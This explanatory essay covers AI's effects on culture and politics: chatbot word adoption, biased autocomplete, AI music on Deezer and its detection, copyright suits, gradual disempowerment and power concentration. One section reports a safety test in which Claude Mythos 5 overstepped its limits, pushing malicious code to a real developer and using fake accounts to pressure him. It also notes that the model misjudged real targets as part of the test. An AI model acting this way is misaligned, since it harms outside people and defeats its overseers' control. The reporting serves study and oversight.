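An experiment with 496 people showed that direct contact with a chatbot can be enough to change people's word choices. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed the pattern in its vocabulary. People copy one another's words to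 a similar degree, but outside the laboratory a few chatbots talk with hundreds of millions of people. However, people lose nothing by preferring "mug" to "cup", and beliefs are harder to pass on than words.

The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below what the synthetic control predicted, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word after press coverage made it known as a sign of AI writing. Newer GPT models also use it much less. "Showcase", "boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, have stayed more common, which suggests that people can resist this kind of influence only where they recognise it.

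### Who chooses the suggestions

The preferences that led Indians to write about sushi and podcasters to say "delve" probably came from the training text and from post-training. It is unlikely that anyone at OpenAI chose them. When Agarwal and colleagues added an instruction to give American suggestions, it made no real difference, because the model already did so by default. A deliberate plan is also improbable because the three companies whose models pushed the student essays in the same direction are competitors.

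The opinion experiments show how easily someone could make a biased writing assistant. Jakesch and colleagues steered GPT-3 with two hidden instructions. They placed the first, which set the side to argue, before the user's text. The model still tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a reminder just before the writer's latest sentence. After that, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. The company behind an email program or word processor could do the same without training a model. Naaman calls deliberate bias of this kind "a very plausible scenario" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

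Such a bias would be harder to catch than one in Grok's public answers on X. Each autocomplete suggestion appears only to the person typing and disappears if she keeps going, so an auditor would have to type many unfinished texts on both sides of an issue and compare the suggestions. Users can partly protect themselves by writing down their own thoughts before asking an AI for help, as Naaman told Science News he does. This fits the evidence that variety survives when people come up with the ideas first.

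Companies could also encourage variety, for example by giving different users suggestions from different models, but they have little commercial reason to do so. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI while the stories as a whole become less varied. A writer whose story improves has no reason to stop using the tool just because other people's stories have become more like hers.

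## AI-generated music on streaming services

AI's role in music is easier to study than its role in letters or essays, because streaming services record both the songs people upload and the songs people play. Since January 2025, the French service Deezer has scanned its uploads for fully AI-generated tracks, meaning those where AI produced the whole recording. By mid-2026, such tracks made up about half of new uploads on the busiest days, but only 1% to 3% of listening.

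### How a prompt becomes a song

Suno and Udio, the two best-known music generators, turn a prompt such as "sad country song about a lost dog" into a finished recording with vocals and instruments. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) reports that Suno admitted in court that it built its models by showing a program millions of recordings.

Most music generators work on a compressed version of the sound, a set of numbers much smaller than the recording, which a decoder then expands into audible sound. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on music from ten generators, including MusicGen and Stable Audio Open. MusicGen adds a small piece of sound at a time, much as a chatbot adds words, while Stable Audio Open starts with random noise and refines the whole passage in steps until it fits the prompt.

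### How a service detects one

*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly by Deezer researchers, explains that the decoder adds small peaks of energy at regularly spaced frequencies. The peaks' positions depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it learned from. A detector averages the energy at each frequency over a track, subtracts the smooth background and checks whether the remaining peaks match a known generator.

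Simple changes to the audio can defeat this. Suppose a generator leaves peaks at 6,000 and 8,000 hertz. Playing the song 25% faster moves them to 7,500 and 10,000, so a simple detector that checks fixed frequencies would miss them. But the upper peak is still a third higher than the lower one. Dugelay and colleagues therefore put frequencies on a logarithmic scale, where a change of speed shifts the whole pattern without stretching it. They then slide the pattern along until it fits.

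Deezer says its tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 AI tracks a day, it would miss about 180. The true number could be higher, since the error rates come from Deezer itself and people can alter their files to avoid detection. The tool also detects only AI-generated sound, so it would miss an AI-composed tune that a band recorded in a studio. It would probably flag a song with lyrics written by a person if the singing and instruments came from Suno.

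### Half the uploads, little of the listening

Deezer first counted about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks uploaded to its service a day (Music Business Worldwide, *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals*). The number had grown to about 90,000 by June 2026 (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026) and was still about that high in October (Deezer, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). The figures in between come from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), a later Deezer announcement (2025), Music Business Worldwide's *The MBW Database* and the law firm Venable (2026).

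| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of plays | Share of those plays judged fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | Not given | Not given |
| April 2025 | Not given | 18% | Not given | Not given |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | Not given | Up to 85% |
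| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | Not given | A majority |
| June to October 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% | Up to 85% (in 2025) |

Fraudulent plays come from bots or other schemes to inflate a song's count. If 85% of AI plays are fraudulent, the share of all plays in which a person chose or at least heard an AI track is

1% to 3% × 0.15 = 0.15% to 0.45%

If 70% of the plays of AI-generated music on Deezer are fraudulent, people listening to that music account for 0.3% to 0.9% of all plays on the service.

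The way streaming services pay gives people a reason to upload music that hardly anyone hears. The services put royalties into a common pool and divide it in proportion to plays, so fake plays take money from real musicians, as Venable explains. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but a hundred plays each of 10,000 songs might not, and AI can supply the 10,000 songs cheaply. Deezer believes that fraud is the main purpose of these uploads, but its figures show only that most of the plays are fake. Many uploaders may be hobbyists whose songs get no plays at all.

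Most streaming fraud doesn't involve AI-generated music, though. About 8% of all plays on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks had 0.5% of plays and 85% of those were fake, they accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of the 8%, or a twentieth of the fraud.

Comparing half of uploads with 1% to 3% of plays also exaggerates how unpopular AI music is, because uploads are all new while listeners can choose from decades of recordings. A fairer comparison uses the whole catalogue. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* puts Deezer's catalogue at 120 million songs. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, or about 11% of that total. AI tracks received 0.5% of plays, so the average AI track was played about one twenty-fifth as often as the average other track. That gap is still large, and fake plays make it look smaller than it is.

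Deezer causes some of the gap itself by excluding AI tracks from its recommendations and playlists, which it says drastically limits how many people come across them. On Deezer's figures, AI tracks' share of plays at least doubled between November 2025 and June 2026, although the broadcaster Alan Cross takes comfort in his view that AI plays are not going up. Fraud may explain the rise, so it is less clear whether real listening grew.

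Listeners who come from other services provide a rough check. Deezer (2026) reports that about 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from competitors in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. A small share of AI music is enough to produce this figure. If one song in 600 were AI-generated and these songs were spread evenly, 57% of people with 500 saved songs would have at least one.

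### Can listeners tell?

In 2025, the polling firm Ipsos ran a survey for Deezer in which 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% failed a test of telling which were which. Those who failed may still have classified some songs correctly. Deezer does not spell out the scoring, but if passing required classifying all three correctly, someone who got two right would have failed. Random guessing would then produce a pass rate of 12.5%. Only 3% passed, so the AI songs probably sounded human to many people.

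A more careful experiment found that listeners have some ability to tell AI songs from human ones. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues played pairs of songs, one AI and one human, to 308 people. Suno users had shared the AI songs on Reddit, and the human songs came from independent artists and predated Suno. When the songs were paired at random, people who named one as the AI song were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the paired songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics.

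A similar song probably helps because the listener can compare the singing and sound quality without being distracted by differences in style. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music. But someone playing a playlist in the background has no similar song for comparison. Songs from newer generators may also be harder to recognise than the AI songs in the study, which dated from February 2025 or earlier.

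### AI acts on the charts

A few AI acts have appeared on music charts. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. This chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, so a few thousand sales can be enough to top it, and the chart is a poor measure of how many people were listening.

Xania Monet, an invented singer, appeared on Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart the same month. This is better evidence of acceptance because the chart measures plays on radio stations, where staff choose the music. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes Monet's lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into songs.

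Billboard now uses Deezer's detector to identify AI tracks on its charts. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said fully AI-generated songs should not be on the main charts alongside human-made ones, up from 52% a year earlier. The major record companies also want to keep AI "slop" off the charts, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026).

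### Lawsuits, licences and new models

Record companies can influence AI music by controlling what the models learn from. In 2025 Udio settled copyright lawsuits with Universal and Warner, and Suno settled with Warner, according to KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno retired all its earlier models when it launched its v6 models in September 2026, as agreed in its settlement with Warner.

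Suno says it trained its v6 model from scratch on recordings licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe, and on data about users' preferences. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026), Suno generates two versions of every song and learns from which one the user prefers. This gives users as a group some influence over future music, but it could also make songs more alike. If 60% of users prefer a big chorus, a model trained to please the typical user may include one in nearly every song, even though 40% would prefer something else. Suno can also encourage variety, and it sells a version called v6-wild for more experimental results.

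AI music companies can also make mass uploading harder. Suno now limits how many songs subscribers can download each month. Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reports that Udio has put copy protection on the music it streams. This should make it harder to move songs to other services.

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. In their first case, filed in June 2024, Suno has admitted that it took training audio from YouTube. It argues that this was fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. The companies filed a second lawsuit in September 2026, accusing Suno of finding a roundabout way to train its v6 model on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second case, which covers more than 60,000 recordings,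 until the fair-use question in the first is settled (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026).

A win for Suno would weaken the record companies' main means of control in the US, since developers could train on recordings without paying. It would not settle the matter in other countries. In July 2026, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich.

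Universal has meanwhile licensed its music for a platform with the AI company ElevenLabs that will let fans make remixes, mashups and new interpretations of songs by participating artists, according to UMG's *UNIVERSAL MUSIC GROUP AND ELEVENLABS ANNOUNCE MULTI-YEAR STRATEGIC AGREEMENT* (2026). Spotify is also developing a remix tool. Angelo's *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (2026) describes such licences as a way to turn AI companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. The licences will probably make new versions of familiar songs more common, because record companies own those songs.

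### What streaming services choose to promote

AI generators add variation to musical culture, but streaming services do much of the selection of what people hear, and their policies differ widely. Bandcamp bans AI-generated tracks, while Tidal allows them but pays nothing for them. Deezer labels them and keeps them out of recommendations, and in July 2026 it said it would delete those that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. It also plans, by the end of 2026, to let users remove AI music from their search results.

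Tidal's approach removes the reward for fraud while still letting a hobbyist share a song with friends. But someone like Jones could earn nothing there from lyrics she wrote herself. Deezer's approach lets popular AI songs earn money, but makes it much harder for new ones to become popular. A service could instead promote AI songs, for example because it owned them and had no royalties to pay. Most listeners would probably not notice, because people are poor at recognising AI music.

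Labels give listeners more control. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 80% of people wanted them, both on fully AI-generated tracks and on songs made with some help from AI. But only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, and 61% would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits from the result on labels, but Ipsos carried out the survey and the majority in favor of labels is large.

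### Musicians who use AI

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes AI music as ranging from autonomous systems to tools that people create with. A songwriter who asks Suno for twenty versions of a chorus, keeps one and records it with her band is using it as a tool. A script is closer to an autonomous system if it generates a thousand songs overnight, uploads them under invented names and has bots play them, possibly without anyone involved ever listening.

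The public makes a similar distinction. In the 2026 survey, 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54% found it unacceptable to use it to create a whole track with little human involvement. In Brazil, 61% agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 37% in the US, where agreement had fallen 17 points since 2025.

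The best argument for these tools is that they let more people make music. Suno has a free model and charges $8 a month for its cheaper subscription, far less than a day in a recording studio. A person with good lyrics and a poor singing voice can now hear her song performed. Services can target the mass uploads with fraud detection and upload limits, so those uploads are no reason to deny her that.

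### Musicians' income and the variety of music

Many musicians fear that AI will take their income. The figure that companies cite most often is a forecast that nearly 25% of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028. It comes from a study for CISAC, an international body representing royalty societies for songwriters and other creators. Music companies, including Deezer, took part in the study. No published study appears to have measured how much income musicians have lost to AI.

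Deezer's figures suggest that musicians on the service still lose little streaming income to AI tracks. If AI tracks had 2% of plays and Deezer paid for all of them, they would take about €2 of every €100 in royalties. Because Deezer does not pay for fraudulent plays, they take closer to 30 cents. They would take more on a service that detects less fraud. Musicians could also lose income that streaming figures don't cover, such as from music for advertisements and online videos, where a client may care more about the price than about who is playing.

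Licences could replace some of the income lost to AI-generated music, but musicians may not receive much of it. Part of Suno's revenue goes to its partner record companies, which decide how to share it with artists, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). The financial terms are undisclosed. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued the two companies over the money from their AI settlements.

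The evidence that music is becoming more alike is weaker still. In Deezer's survey, 54% of people expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic-sounding music to streaming services, but that is an opinion about the future. The experiments on homogenisation in writing make the worry reasonable, and researchers could run a similar test on music. Figueiredo and colleagues used an embedding model to find similar pairs of songs, and the same method could show whether each year's songs are more alike than the previous year's. Such a study should weight each song by how often people play it. Otherwise, 90,000 nearly identical tracks a day could make music look much less varied even if nobody listened to them.

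## Whether people could gradually lose control of politics and culture

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that economies, governments and cultures have all served people partly because they needed people to work, pay, cooperate and take part. If AI can do those things instead, people may lose much of their influence. Human participation still matters on Deezer, for example, where a song that only bots play earns nothing, so anyone who wants royalties has to please human listeners.

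On this argument, people could gradually lose control if companies, governments and ordinary users kept choosing AI wherever it did a job better or more cheaply than a person. This could happen without machines rebelling or anyone plotting.

### The six premises

People sometimes influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but they also do so without trying, because the institutions depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, so most companies have to make things people want and pay people to make them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Customs need people to practise them, so a custom that ruins its community tends to die out.

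Kulveit and colleagues set out their case as six claims, which vary a lot in how much evidence they have.

| Premise | Evidence or forecast? |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees it | Evidence, including many cases where states turned on their own people |
| They do so partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation | Some historical evidence, but no society without that dependence exists for comparison |
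| If AI reduces the dependence, they will serve people less well | Forecast |
| AI will pursue rewards that are bad for people more effectively than people do | Small examples, such as AI songs uploaded for streaming fraud; a forecast for whole economies |
| Harm in one system spreads to the others | Evidence that it can; a forecast that it would overwhelm the checks between them |
| People end up permanently without influence, and might not survive | Forecast |

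Most of the argument depends on the third premise, which also assumes that AI will take over most human work. That assumption looks more plausible than it did when the paper came out in January 2025. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. But software is unusually easy to automate, and Anthropic still employs people to decide what to build.

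There is less evidence that institutions would then stop serving people, though Carvalho (2025) offers some historical support in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He writes that after the industrial revolution, the advanced economies built welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution. If he is right, people got pensions and public schools partly because it was dangerous for governments to ignore the public. Governments may also have had other motives, which could outlast the threat.

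### A government funded by AI profits

The closest existing example is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. It can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal, and people who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect.

Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, and each tax brings in 10% less when the income it applies to drops by 10%.

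| | Today | Funded by AI profits |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's wages and spending | 85 billion | 10 billion |
| Taxes on company profits | 15 billion | 90 billion |
| Loss if people become 10% poorer | 8.5 billion | 1 billion |
| Loss if company profits fall by 10% | 1.5 billion | 9 billion |

Today, this government has a strong financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work. Once it depends on AI profits for revenue, neglecting schools will hardly affect the budget, while a rule that AI companies dislike could cost it 9 billion. The finance minister may care about people as much as before, but she will find it harder to defend spending on them.

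The government could use taxes on AI to pay everyone an income. That would keep people fed, but they would then depend on the state for money, whereas the state used to depend on them. A government could threaten to stop the payments to anyone who joined a protest.

Politicians care about more than revenue, though. Retired people in rich democracies often receive more from the state than they pay in, and parties court them anyway because they vote. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. Neither example fully answers the argument, because most Norwegians of working age still have jobs and pay tax, and the governments that look after retired people still need everyone else's work.

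### How harm could spread

People might hope to use one system to repair another, for example by electing a government that limits what companies may automate, but one system can also damage another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence government policy and public attitudes. AI companies that earned most of a country's income would have far more money for this than tobacco companies did. A government that regulated AI-made culture to protect its citizens would also gain power over what they read and watch.

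Culture might also drift without any company or government directing it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posts of their conversations with Sydney and journalists' articles about it entered the training text of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce Sydney-like behaviour in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating. But customs have always needed people to keep them alive, and this piece of culture now survives in models that can reproduce it on request.

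### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that people would still have the vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians might ask AI what to legislate, how to write it and even what the existing law means. That is a real risk, but politicians can take advice without losing power. Albania's prime minister is still legally responsible for his AI minister, and voters can remove him. Voters would have lost much more control if the next government could not run the ministries without the same software.

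People would also keep their property, and those with shares in AI companies would profit. In reply, the paper cites Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many stayed rich. Their case therefore supports what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in decisions. It gives weaker support to absolute disempowerment, in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford the basics. Many people also own no shares to protect them.

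A more promising idea is to give everyone an AI that faithfully defends their interests. It could read a 900-page bill, find the clause that would hurt its user and argue against it. Kulveit and colleagues list such delegates among their own proposed remedies, but they don't think it is enough for each AI to do what its user wants. Suppose ten haulage firms each ask an obedient AI for advice. Each AI correctly warns that the firm will lose its customers unless it replaces its drivers with machines, so all ten firms replace them, even if every owner would rather keep them. To prevent this, the firms would need a rule that bound all ten. AI delegates might be good at negotiating one, since they could bargain quickly and cheaply, but the richest clients would probably have the best delegates.

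Finally, people might notice this happening and reverse it. Some already object to AI's effects. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But 77% worried about electricity costs, and people who resist a higher bill may not resist a slow loss of political influence. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew report in which 62% of people expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within 20 years, but only 28% expected an effect on their own job.

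Even people who notice that they are losing control may find it hard to act. Limits on AI mean giving up some of its benefits, so companies will look for ways around them, and a country that adopts limits alone may fall behind. The worry about falling behind is persuasive for armies, where it can be fatal, but less persuasive for courts, because a country that keeps human judges doesn't lose much to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process, but they believe people can still intervene.

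### The fear that a few people will steer

Other writers worry that AI will put a few people in charge. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three ways this could happen. A small group could seize a government with the help of AI, become so rich that it could ignore governments, or make it too hard for everyone else to understand what was going on. These three ways might reinforce one another.

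Large projects have always needed many people, who could object or leave. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A group with a large enough AI workforce could do without most human help, even in a coup. It might also train AI systems that appeared to serve an army or ministry but were secretly loyal to one person.

In Hadshar's fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's AI advisers. The advisers slightly favour Apex in every risk assessment and recommendation. By 2035, Apex's executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to.

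Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks people have paid too much attention to whether humans can control AI and too little to "who controls those who control the AI". He expects elites to lose interest in public education once they no longer need educated workers, and sees no reason they would support a universal basic income. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be terrible if it happened, and considers competition policy a critical tool for preventing it.

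Hadshar also gives reasons why power might stay distributed. AI may turn out less powerful than expected, or competitors may catch up with the leader. Voters, the media and people who are powerful today would have a lot to lose, and would resist if they could tell what was happening.

### How to tell the two apart

Both fears involve a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes, so seeing such a government would not show which fear was coming true. Most of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose would not show this either. AI's share of the economy, the share of popular culture that AI makes and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes could all rise in the same way whether a few people or nobody was steering.

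A better test is whether the people at the top can change direction when they try. If they are in control, they should succeed, and the direction should change again when someone else takes over. Grok's political answers shifted after its owner complained, which fits this pattern on a small scale. If nobody is in control, companies with very different owners should drift the same way, and an owner who tries to reverse course should lose customers to those who don't. Models from three competing companies all pushed student essays towards the same style, which is a small example of such drift. However, nobody has tested whether one of those companies could reverse course without losing customers.

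Suppose AI drafts a country's budget every year. If one minister's office regularly rewrites the draft to suit itself, a few people are in control, but if nobody dares to change a line because no one understands how that would affect the rest of the budget, everyone has lost control. The first situation could lead to the second, since a small group that seized power with AI might come to depend on systems it did not understand.

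The remedies for concentrated power and gradual disempowerment can conflict, so it matters which fear is more realistic. Hadshar suggests sharing the best AI widely, when that is safe, to prevent a monopoly. But more competitors could mean more pressure to replace people, which drives gradual disempowerment. A sole developer would face less of that pressure but would have far too much power.

### An agent that went beyond its task

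AI systems can also do things that nobody asked for. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. After its permitted attempts failed, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

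The developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

The test differed from ordinary use because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to The Record, the institute said its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, but that it had not expected anything so severe. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers at first didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

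In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often decided that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Constantin reports that Mythos 5 carried on even after being told that its targets were real, and that newer Claude models began the attack far less often.

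A simulated replay is weak evidence in one respect, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated is right. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence. That seems wise, since the model attacked real people in July.

This is still a long way from political power. The agent had no political aim. The testers gave it the goal of retrieving the data, and it chose only the methods. One developer stopped the attack by saying no, and the agent had no money, office or followers it could use to overrule that decision. To hold power over a government, it would need all three for years, while opponents tried to take them away.

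The fake accounts are more relevant to politics than the hacking. A property company might tell an agent to get a building project approved, and the agent might invent residents who support it. This would mislead planning officials just as if the company had ordered the deception, but the company might not know about it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people think humans should eventually choose to hand certain decisions to AI. In November 2026, the leading developers began to argue about this publicly. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills attributed this account to unnamed people familiar with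 the company's internal discussions.

Mills connected this view with remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps guided by human values. But he has said there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

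Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Castro, he believes that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the article had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that automation may sometimes need to slow or stop, for example when AI helps build its successors without enough human supervision. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

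Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" to position themselves commercially and politically while building much the same products.

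Others took less clear positions. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that the expectation of a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and that some people there welcome a handover while others don't. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), he wrote that his team's main question is how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency. Elon Musk has long predicted that people will be "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligent AI, though he has also backed technology that would connect human brains to computers.

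Amodei, Wang and Altman all say that people should stay in control of society, so their stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. All three also lead the development of systems that do more and more work without people. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it becomes harder to apply as AI takes on more tasks. Assessing one application for disability benefits is a task, but an AI that assesses every application, drafts the criteria and hears the appeals is doing a large part of a government's job, even if nobody decided that it should govern.

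People who favour handing more decisions to AI often point to self-driving cars, but the argument for those cars does not fully carry over to politics. If the cars crash less than human drivers, they say, it makes sense for people to drive much less. That works for cars because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and the passenger still chooses the destination. In politics, people disagree about the goals. An AI might predict the effects of a tax better than any finance minister, but no prediction can settle how much a country should take from the rich to give to the poor.

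### What human control would require

A few weeks earlier, on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV had said in a speech to AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican that some decisions must never pass to machines. He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He gave the example of a person who ends up on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, and whom officials may come to treat as mere data.

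By that standard, an official who signs whatever the software recommends would not be in control. The Pope also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personality, because this could hide human responsibility and leave injured people facing a faceless entity. Someone who loses out in a tender or benefits case, for example, needs a person or an institution to sue.

Leo also rejected the idea that the outcome is already fixed. In the English text reproduced in Marcus's *Report from the Vatican* (2026), he said that AI's future depends on human choices, so people have a responsibility to guide its uses, change them and sometimes reject them. He thought agreeing on principles was easier than putting them into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) reports that he called finding international institutions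 that can do so the "most urgent" challenge. He asked for shared standards, independent supervision and clear ways to challenge decisions and compensate people for harm.

Autonomous weapons show why this is difficult. The Pope urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. According to Mills, Amodei had argued in February that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. A government could sincerely agree with both, preferring a world without such weapons but hesitating to give up its own unless somebody could check that its rivals had done the same.
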